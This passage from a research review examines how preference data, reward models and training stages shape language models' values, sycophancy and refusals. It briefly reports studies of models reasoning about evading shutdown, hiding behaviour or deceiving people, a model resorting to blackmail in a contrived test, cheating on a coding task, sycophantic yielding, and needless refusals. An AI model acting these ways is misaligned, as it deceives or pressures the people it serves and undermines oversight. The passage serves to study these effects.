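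Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't show which one affects the other, since better answers may also sound more confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence that the crowdworkers were mistaken, although the researchers knew the hypothesis and an outside checker might not have.

Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that preference training passes this mistake on to a model. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality, but those models differed from it in many ways besides RLHF.

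### Finding features without choosing them first

Each of these audits started with features that the researchers already suspected. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method for finding features that nobody had thought to list. It has three steps:

1. Convert both responses into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to describe each difference using only about four of 32 available features.
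2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is especially strong, and ask it to describe the difference in words. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the resulting labels don't match it.
3. Estimate how much each remaining feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the difference in length held fixed.

The first two steps show which preferences a dataset can measure. If both responses in every pair reflect secular values, no annotator can express a preference for traditional ones. The responses in PRISM, a dataset in which annotators discussed contentious subjects, came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, the developers told a single model to write four responses with diverse values. Those responses differed more in content, such as whether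 they discussed social justice.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the features they found and how each changed a response's win rate, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
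| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises practical steps over mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and omits criticism | +12 |
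| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

Across the datasets, people consistently preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, but many of their other preferences differed by dataset. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was a strong advantage on Chatbot Arena, while in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature compared. Reddit users favoured responses that stressed harms and negative consequences, while Community Alignment annotators disfavoured them.

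Developers often combine such datasets for training. This can give the reward model contradictory labels, as pooling the two kinds of label in HH-RLHF did. Opposing preferences may cancel out, or the larger dataset may have more influence.

The features explain much of what people chose. They scored 0.672 on average at predicting choices, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the full text. Some Community Alignment annotators had written down their reasons for choosing a response. In 60 percent of 5,000 cases, the reason matched at least one feature the method had found in that pair of responses, compared with 33 percent for features picked at random from those absent from the pair.

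These effects are correlations, so a feature may predict choices without having influenced the annotator, but a reward model can still learn it. In Community Alignment, for example, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left. Movva and colleagues read the responses and found that the mentions were mostly irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these choices might still penalise sustainability when a user asks about it.

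### Mistakes and differences of taste

Some of these leanings are mistakes by the evaluators' own standards. When Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to find factual errors, confident wording made them miss some. More time, access to sources or expert annotators could reduce such mistakes, and the original evaluators would presumably welcome the correction.

Other differences would remain even if everyone had perfect information. Community Alignment annotators varied most in whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent preferred paragraphs. Neither group is wrong, and a model that always writes lists serves the minority badly. The researchers improved their predictions slightly by learning each annotator's preference on this feature from up to 16 of that person's conversations. They chose formatting because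 adapting to it is less risky than adapting to someone's politics.

The votes against refusals on Chatbot Arena are harder to classify. Some might come from irritation at a model that refuses harmless requests. But in the pairs where the feature was strongest, one response had correctly refused a toxic request, and voters had usually chosen the other, which often contained unsafe content. These voters may have wanted the model to fulfill the toxic request.

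Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent, and its other scores didn't change significantly. This is probably an improvement for a public product. But the researchers were overruling the voters' preference, whereas with factual errors they would have been helping annotators do what they were trying to do.

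An audit can't show whether evaluators who favor agreement with the user are making a mistake or expressing a real preference. A crowdworker who believes a persuasive falsehood has made a mistake, while one who prefers a sympathetic reply to a blunt one may know exactly what the sympathetic reply leaves out.

### What the reward model inherits from its base model

Reward models also inherit biases from the language models they are built on, so their scores don't only reflect evaluators' preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of this bias remains after reward-model training.

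One audit tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead. Psychologists had already sorted some of the words into agency, which concerns individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends").

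On the positive questions, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, conventionally a small to medium effect, but were clearer among the highest-scoring words. On average, Gemma's top ten contained five communion words and no agency words, while Llama's contained 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. In earlier work by the same group, two reward models from one developer were trained on the same preference data, but one gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and the other to versions of "Freedom".

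Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the probabilities that instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models gave these words, and also in the versions that had only been through pretraining. To compare the models over the whole vocabulary, they reused the idea behind DPO, that the log-ratio of two models' probabilities acts as a reward. If p is the probability that Gemma gives a word and q is the probability that Llama gives it, the score is

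½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

A word gets a high score if turning Gemma into Llama would require training to make that word more likely. Multiplying by the average probability filters out words that neither model would use. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" ranked first among more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting token. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested, and the gap tended to be wider for larger models.

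More preference data narrowed the gap between reward models but didn't always close it. The researchers trained Llama and Gemma reward models with identical settings on up to 106,000 comparisons. In a run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap shrank early, then stabilised about a third of the way through training. Across the runs, mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many comparisons.

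Another team's reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and may also preserve its leanings.

The method mostly tests one-word answers, so it is less certain how much these leanings affect the scores of full responses. The group's earlier work found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens. If the leanings carry over, a base model can influence RLHF through both the reference model, which the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to, and the reward model that scores the responses. A larger β would strengthen the reference model's influence and weaken the reward model's.

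### Human evaluators and AI judges

The cleanest way to test whether an AI judge differs from the people it replaces is to have both judge the same pairs. Sharma and colleagues came close by giving their misconception pairs to both the Claude 2 reward model and crowdworkers.

People and the reward model both usually favoured the correction that explained itself, but did so less reliably on harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the reward model scored the persuasive falsehood higher 45 percent of the time. When the correction gave no explanation, it scored the falsehood higher on 95 percent of all the misconceptions. The reward model seems to have given a lot of weight to how well a response argued its case. Anthropic had trained it on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness, so its similarity to people here comes partly from its training data. A language model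 that judges from a written prompt might behave differently.

Developers can change an AI judge's preferences by changing its instructions. Sharma and colleagues added, before each conversation, a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. With this addition, the same reward model selected less sycophantic responses.

Instructions can also push a judge the other way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that could lead an AI judge to reward agreement if written into its scoring guide, and selected 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning, using guides that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, models trained under guides that emphasised the values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those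 trained under guides that suppressed them. This figure isn't typical of scoring guides in general, because the researchers picked values they expected to cause this problem. Among randomly chosen values, some made inappropriate agreement more common and others less common.

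## Checkpoint studies: what changes at each training stage

Audits show what a model could learn from preference data. To find out what models do learn, and when, researchers test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training. If a trait already appears in the copy saved after instruction tuning, preference training didn't introduce it. Some researchers have concluded from these tests that instruction tuning sets most of a model's values, but others have found clear changes during preference training.

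### Stances on public questions

The most detailed evidence for the first view comes from *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion, first with instruction tuning and then with preference training. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", came from people in 75 countries who had contributed to the PRISM dataset.

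The researchers sampled five answers to each question. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities for each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent. They measured the effect of a training stage as the change in a stance's average probability during that stage, so a shift of +0.38 means a stance became 38 percentage points more common.

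The instruction tuning used two public datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers written by another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's neutral answers by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first 9 percent of training steps. Alpaca left neutral answers almost unchanged (+0.01) but raised supportive ones by 0.15.

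These differences match the training data. Among the examples that resembled the test questions, 72 percent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive. Neither dataset was built to teach opinions, but each model learned the stances that were common in its examples.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models further on about 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback or the same number from HH-RLHF. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and stops widening the gap once the chosen response leads by a set margin. The table shows the shifts after training on UltraFeedback.

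| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| | Oppose | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| | Oppose | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

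Bhatia and colleagues call this "minimal to no value drift". The 27 shifts average only 0.09 in size, but the largest is 0.27, about 70 percent of the 0.38 shift they present as a particularly large effect of instruction tuning. On immigration, SimPO raised support more than instruction tuning on Alpaca had.

Neutral answers also became rarer in all nine cases. When the researchers examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples, 62 percent were refusals and 38 percent were balanced discussions. The models had therefore probably learned to avoid many of the questions, and preference training partly undid this. That would fit the audits, in which PRISM's annotators marked down responses that gave no opinion and Chatbot Arena's voters marked down refusals.

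The two stages also differed in how much training they involved. WildChat supplied about 256,000 examples, four times the number of preference pairs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 40 times higher in instruction tuning than in PPO or SimPO. Developers often use settings like these, so the comparison reflects common practice fairly well, but it is weaker evidence of how much each method could change a model.

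### Pairs built to disagree

Bhatia and colleagues argue that the shifts are small because the two responses in a standard preference pair seldom take different stances. They classified the chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF in the same way as the models' answers, and found almost no difference in stance for most pairs. The responses differed mainly in length, tone and style. When both responses are neutral, evaluators' choices between them can't teach a model to favour or oppose immigration.

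To test this, the researchers built pairs that did differ in stance. For each of 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics, a Qwen model wrote one response supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting response was always the chosen one in one version of the dataset, and the opposing response was always chosen in the other. The table shows how much the favoured stance rose in the smallest Llama model after it had been trained on WildChat.

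| Topic | Stance the labels favoured | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| | Oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

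The DPO results support the explanation. With pairs that differed in stance, DPO shifted the model by more than instruction tuning had.

These results fit less well with another of the paper's conclusions, that DPO amplifies stances the model already has and moves it only partway towards others. The opposing stance on abortion rose by 0.90, so it must have ended at 0.90 or higher. On six of the 11 topics, this Llama model's favoured stance rose more under the opposing labels than under the supporting ones. The conclusion fits the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 better, because the opposing labels had the smaller effect on nine topics. The paper's main text calls the 0.46 change for immigration a rise in support, but the full results in the appendix show that it was a rise in opposition.

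In DPO, as in RLHF, a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. Bhatia and colleagues also reverse this for DPO, writing that a smaller β keeps the policy closer, though they describe β correctly for PPO.

PPO hardly changed the model even with these pairs, and the researchers attribute this to the KL penalty. But they set β to 0.05 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO, so the penalty was weaker for PPO, unless its reward model had learned much smaller reward differences. The learning rate may be a better explanation, because DPO's was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. They varied β but used only one learning rate for each method, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the algorithms.

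PPO's small effect may also depend on the starting model. According to the appendix, PPO with opposing labels raised opposition by 0.37 on immigration and 0.54 on economic policy in models trained on Alpaca. These figures need checking because the appendix lists identical shifts for a Llama model and a Qwen model on every topic, so at least one set must be a mistake.

### Why instruction tuning overwrites and DPO multiplies

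*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how the two kinds of training affect a model's existing leaning. The researchers used survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They instruction-tuned copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama base model on 11 mixtures of answers, from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. The resulting models ranged from always siding with Republicans to siding with Democrats 99 percent of the time. The researchers then trained each model again on a new mixture.

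A second round of instruction tuning on a roughly even mixture of both groups' answers made every model neutral between them, however partisan it had been. DPO on an even mixture left the models close to their original positions, and it made a strongly partisan model neutral only when the other side's answers were a clear majority of the data.

The theory predicts both results, since instruction tuning copies the proportions in its data, while preference training keeps the reference model's ratio between answers that evaluators like equally. Ordinary preference data contain little that favors either side on immigration, so they should leave the stances from instruction tuning mostly in place, much as Bhatia and colleagues found.

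Instruction tuning also exaggerated the majority in its data, although in theory a model trained to the exact optimum would reproduce the split. Scoring only each model's most likely answer could produce this effect, but Liu and colleagues report that it remained when they used the full probabilities. The effect was weakest in models whose training ended with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. So amplifying a majority isn't unique to preference training, even if the theory predicts it only there.

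These figures come from questions that appeared in the training data in reworded form. On other questions, the models shifted in the same direction but by less.

### Olmo 3 and refusals

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) found a larger role for preference training in Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model family. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model after each training stage. This model goes through instruction tuning twice, first on long reasoning examples and then on direct answers, before DPO and reinforcement learning.

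Each of their 43,960 test queries makes the model choose implicitly between two of 265 values. For each query, Claude 4 Opus wrote 14 sample responses, ranging from strongly against to strongly in favour of each value. An AI judge used these samples to rate how far Olmo's response favoured each value, and the value with the higher rating won. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the wins and losses to score and rank every value.

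The ranking of values changed most during the second round of instruction tuning and during DPO. Safety-related values, such as responsiveness to trauma and suitability for the user's age, rose during instruction tuning, whose data included examples of how to handle harmful requests. They fell during DPO, while values such as luxury and goal orientation rose. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking least, perhaps because its rewards came from checkable answers.

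Most of the change during DPO came from Olmo refusing less often. For many of the safety-related values, the sample response that most favoured the value was a refusal, so a model that refuses less scores lower on all of them. Sun and colleagues predicted the changes fairly well without training a model. They subtracted Olmo's internal activations for each rejected response from those for the chosen one, and compared the average difference with a direction representing each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, but they suspect the method mostly detected the single change in refusals.

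This helps explain why the two studies disagree. The test by Bhatia and colleagues counts both a refusal to discuss immigration and a balanced account of the debate as neutral. A pair that contrasts them therefore registers as having no difference in stance, even though it teaches the model something about refusing. Preference training can thus change how readily a model answers without changing its opinions. The same effect may partly account for the fall in neutral answers after training on UltraFeedback.

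The preference for fewer refusals in Olmo's data came largely from language models. Most of the pairs came from delta learning, in which developers take one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and mark the stronger model's response as chosen without comparing the two. The method relies on the stronger model's response usually being better, and on that difference being useful even if neither response is excellent. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports about 200,000 such pairs for Think, the reasoning version of Olmo, and about 260,000 pairs for the Instruct version, including multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. Human evaluators could have influenced these choices only indirectly, through the earlier training of the models involved.

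The effect of a preference pair also depends on the model being trained. Sun and colleagues used DPO to train the instruction-tuned Olmo on the harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, in which the chosen response is the safer of the two, and Olmo became less safe. They attribute this to the chosen responses, which were still much less safe than what Olmo would have written. In another experiment, they reversed the labels on 16,000 of Olmo's own preference pairs. This raised the values associated with refusing and changed the model more than the original labels did. They conclude that reinforcing what instruction tuning had taught was easier than reversing it.

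A small study of the Think version also found changes after DPO. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the model's checkpoints 76 tasks that test for reasoning about actions such as evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour or deceiving people. GPT-4o classified 25 percent of responses as containing such reasoning after instruction tuning and 38 percent after DPO. The share peaked at 46 percent early in reinforcement learning and fell to 12 percent in the final model.

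The rise during DPO is uncertain. The reasoning newly appeared on 18 tasks and disappeared from 8, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 69 percent of responses. Still, the sequence shows a risk in comparing only two checkpoints, since testing the model only after instruction tuning and at the end would have missed the rise in between.

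### Gemini with instruction tuning alone

The best evidence from a leading commercial model covers only two points in training. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team started with versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and instruction-tuned them on Gemini's usual data. The team then compared them with the public versions, which had also been through the later stages. Two members of the team, Engels and Conmy, had also worked on the Olmo study.

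They ran several kinds of test:

- In ethical dilemmas, they measured how often the model made the wrong decision and whether it recognised that it was being tested.
- On harmful requests and harmless ones that looked harmful, they counted unsafe answers and needless refusals.
- In a programming task, they checked whether the model cheated to get a better time.
- On 50,000 anonymised prompts from users, AI raters looked for a list of unwanted behaviours.

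The instruction-tuned models and the public models had very similar results. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-related properties come from pretraining and instruction tuning together, which they hadn't expected. They warn against extending this conclusion to other model families and say it may change in future versions of Gemini. Many of the behaviours flagged in users' conversations were probably false alarms.

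The result is hard to reconcile with the view that a commercial model gets its caution mainly from preference training. But the comparison covers all the later stages together, so it can't show whether one stage changed the model and another changed it back. The tests also measured safety, so a model's answers could become longer or warmer without changing its scores.

Two models with similar averages can also treat particular questions differently. Huang and Cai (2026) show this for sycophancy in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, using 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models. They presented short moral stories, including one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They inserted a verdict as if the model had already given it, then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. They measured yielding by how much more often the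 model abandoned the verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark.

Most of the model lines already yielded before instruction tuning began. In Olmo 3, the figure rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps late in pretraining, when the developers added data that contained instructions. All the training after pretraining changed the average by a median of 11 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. These averages give little support to the idea that preference training creates sycophancy.

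Huang and Cai used earlier checkpoints to predict which questions each final model would yield to users' opinions on most, after allowing for how the model behaved without pressure. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the checkpoint after instruction tuning removed 53 percent of the remaining prediction error and the one after DPO removed 92 percent, so DPO had changed which questions the model yielded on most. For Olmo 3 Think, the figures were 89 and 91 percent, so instruction tuning had already settled most of the pattern.

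### Where variety disappears

The Think and Instruct versions differ in the same way in the variety of their responses. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt from 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, on 15 kinds of task from mathematics to story writing. They measured variety as the average distance between the responses' embeddings. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

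| Version | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's own round of instruction tuning started from the Think model after its instruction tuning, which had only 38 percent of the base model's variety. Instruct's round raised this by 24 points to 62 percent, so the −38 for Instruct is what remained of the earlier loss. DPO then removed 23 of the 62 points, more than a third, compared with only 4 of 38 in the Think version.

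Karouzos and colleagues think the instruction data explain much of this. Two teacher models wrote the Think version's 2.3 million examples, so the model learned a narrow range of answers and DPO had little variety left to remove. The Instruct data came from more sources. This would also help explain why Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF reduced variety relative to instruction tuning, since the size of the loss depends on how varied the model was beforehand. But the preference pairs also differed between the two versions, so the instruction data may not be the whole explanation.

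Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than 10 percent of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, and 83 percent remained on a test of following precise instructions. In story writing, both versions lost about 63 percent of the base model's variety, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

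The loss of variety matters more for contested questions. On prompts from PRISM, the variety of the Think version's responses fell by 78 percent. The responses still used varied vocabulary, but their meanings were much more alike. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell which views disappeared, because they measured only how similar the responses are.

### Preferences passed on through demonstrations

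Even if instruction tuning sets most of a model's stances, evaluators' preferences may still influence them, because the demonstrations often come from other language models that may have learned from evaluators. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had very probably trained on human comparisons, as it had InstructGPT. Bhatia and colleagues trace the neutral answers in WildChat to GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse. If OpenAI's annotators rewarded that tendency, a model trained on WildChat would acquire their preference by imitation, and the preference would appear in a checkpoint study as an effect of instruction tuning.

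This account requires that a model's traits pass to another model through its answers, and that those traits originally came from preference training. There is good evidence for the first condition. In a follow-up to the Gemini comparison, Google DeepMind's team studied three unwanted traits: expressing distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, doubting that the year was really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario. They trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's instruction data, changing only the source of the answers.

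The model trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro doubted the date and used blackmail. Both traits largely disappeared when the training answers came from Olmo's own data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. When other models wrote the answers, the trained model's scores tended to follow those of the model that wrote them. The distress depended much less on which model wrote the answers.

The traits were also hard to filter out. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts was enough to make the model doubt the date, and replacing only those answers with Olmo's removed the doubt. But deleting those prompts barely reduced the doubt. The same was true of blackmail and the 540 prompts that involved role-play. The team doesn't know what in the remaining answers caused the traits.

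Liu and colleagues report a similar result for political and social opinions. They used the models they had trained on survey answers as teachers for smaller models. The smaller models acquired the teachers' leanings even though the data used to train them contained no explicit opinion questions.

There is much less evidence for the second part. Neither experiment shows that the traits passed between models came from human or AI evaluators' judgements. Evaluators are unlikely to have rewarded doubts about the year, and GPT-3.5 may have learned to refuse from OpenAI's own demonstrations rather than from comparisons. It is therefore plausible that evaluators' preferences reach new models through instruction data, but none of these studies tested the whole process.

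A direct test would need two teacher models that differ only in preference training. Researchers could take an instruction-tuned model, train one copy on comparisons with a known leaning, and have both copies write demonstrations on unrelated subjects for training student models. If only the students of the preference-trained copy picked up the leaning, evaluators' choices would have influenced models that were not trained on any comparisons.

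## Surveys: whose opinions the trained models express

Checkpoint studies can show when a model's stances changed, but not which people share them. To find that out, researchers ask a model questions from opinion polls and compare its answers with those of population groups. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) established this method with OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls of Americans. Pew records its respondents' backgrounds, so the researchers could compare each model with 60 groups, such as Democrats, Mormons or people over 65.

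### Measuring the distance

For each question, the researchers read off the probability the model gives to each answer letter, leave out "refused", and rescale the rest to add up to one. They then compute the Wasserstein distance W between the model's answers and the group's. This is the smallest amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how many steps along the scale it moves. With N possible answers, W is at most N − 1, so the score is

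alignment = average over questions of 1 − W/(N − 1)

Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a group choose them. The table gives the scores of four imaginary models.

| Model's answers (%) | W | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 / 20 / 20 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 0 / 0 / 0 / 100 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

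A model that picks answers at random scores 0.83, while one that always gives the group's most common answer scores only 0.67. So a high score can mean that a model shares a group's opinions, or just that its answers are spread across the options.

### Base models and feedback-trained models

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now superseded. The table compares davinci, a large base model, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained using reinforcement learning from human feedback.

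| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

text-davinci-003 was further than davinci from every group here, including liberals. It was closest to liberals because it had moved away from them least, although the result is usually summarized as human feedback making models more liberal.

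The scores were lower mainly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer. It gave answers approving of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time, a higher rate than in any large group of Democrats. When the researchers sharpened each group's answers towards its most common one, the model matched liberals and moderates well. The theory predicts something like this, since a small β turns a 60/40 split among evaluators into nearly unanimous answers from the model.

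The base models may score higher partly because their answers are vague. Ada, a much smaller base model than davinci, outscored it with every ideological and income group.

Feedback training didn't always have this effect. AI21's feedback-trained model resembled the same groups as the base models, and even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion. The companies hadn't published complete descriptions of their models, so davinci and text-davinci-003 may differ in more than feedback training.

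Later studies have applied similar tests to newer models. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) asked five models to state what percentage of a group would choose each answer. Claude 3.5 scored about 92 out of 100 for both Americans under 30 and those over 65, two groups that the older models had matched unequally. OLMo 2, a much smaller model, scored 69 for the young and 62 for the old. These scores aren't comparable with the 2023 ones, because a model can accurately estimate a group's answers without giving the same answers itself. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) treats stated percentages and answer probabilities as separate measures, and examines how often they disagree about a group's most likely answer.

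*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that current models come closest to public opinion in English- and Spanish-speaking countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile, and are further from it in Myanmar and Egypt. Steering a model by language helped in more than 82 percent of 240 tests, although translating the questions made no difference in an earlier study of Claude. All these scores describe finished models, so they don't separate the effect of preference training from that of earlier stages.

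### Forced answers and free ones

OpinionQA's method ignores everything a model might write except an answer letter. If a model would open 99 percent of its replies with a disclaimer that it has no opinions, answer "agree" in 0.8 percent and answer "disagree" in 0.2 percent, the method would record 80 percent agreement.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten chat models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" and four degrees of agreement, with no neutral option. When the prompt listed the options but didn't insist on one, three of the four GPT models never chose any, and the most compliant of the ten chose one 76 percent of the time. The researchers read 100 of the replies that made no valid choice. The model set out both sides of the argument in 63 of them and refused to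 answer in only 6.

Most earlier studies using this test told models to pick an option. Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 usually complied, but that its answers then changed with small changes in wording. Asking it to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement moved it further on the chart than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Across ten wordings of the question, it switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements. Open-ended questions, which are closer to ordinary use, also changed its answers.

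This is a serious problem for placing a model at an exact point on a political map, but less serious for claims about which way it leans. GPT-3.5 and Mistral, the two models tested with different wordings, stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart throughout. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds, citing evidence that models lean the same way across different questionnaires.

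Another objection to human questionnaires is that they presume a respondent with coherent preferences about the world. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* and instead label the values that appear in a model's ordinary replies.

### Who the evaluators were

OpenAI's feedback-trained models most resembled groups that were liberal, well educated and well off. Santurkar and colleagues point out that this fits what OpenAI reported about InstructGPT's contractors, who were mostly young, Southeast Asian or White, and college-educated. Almost none were over 65, an age group that all nine models represented poorly.

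The match doesn't show that the contractors' opinions caused the models' answers. OpenAI hasn't published who labelled the data for its commercial models, as Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge. OpinionQA also compares models only with Americans, so it can't detect a resemblance to public opinion in Southeast Asia. The contractors followed written guidelines and wrote demonstrations as well as ranking responses, so the guidelines or the demonstrations could have produced the same leaning. The profile of the contractors is also incomplete, because the survey was voluntary. Only 19 of about 40 contractors answered the job satisfaction questionnaire that Ouyang and colleagues sent with it.

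Other early datasets also relied on few people. The annotators Stiennon and colleagues hired to compare Reddit summaries were more likely to be White and American. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that HH-RLHF's 169,000 comparisons came from 115 annotators, 28 of whom supplied most of the judgements. The paper's dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

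*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating of a model's reply to a profile of the person who gave it. The 1,500 participants were crowdworkers from 75 countries, including samples meant to mirror the British and American populations. They wrote their own prompts and rated replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They had no guidelines on what makes a good reply, so the ratings reflect their own standards more directly than InstructGPT's labels do. But everyone had to speak English, and the sample still leans White, Western and educated.

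### How much people disagree

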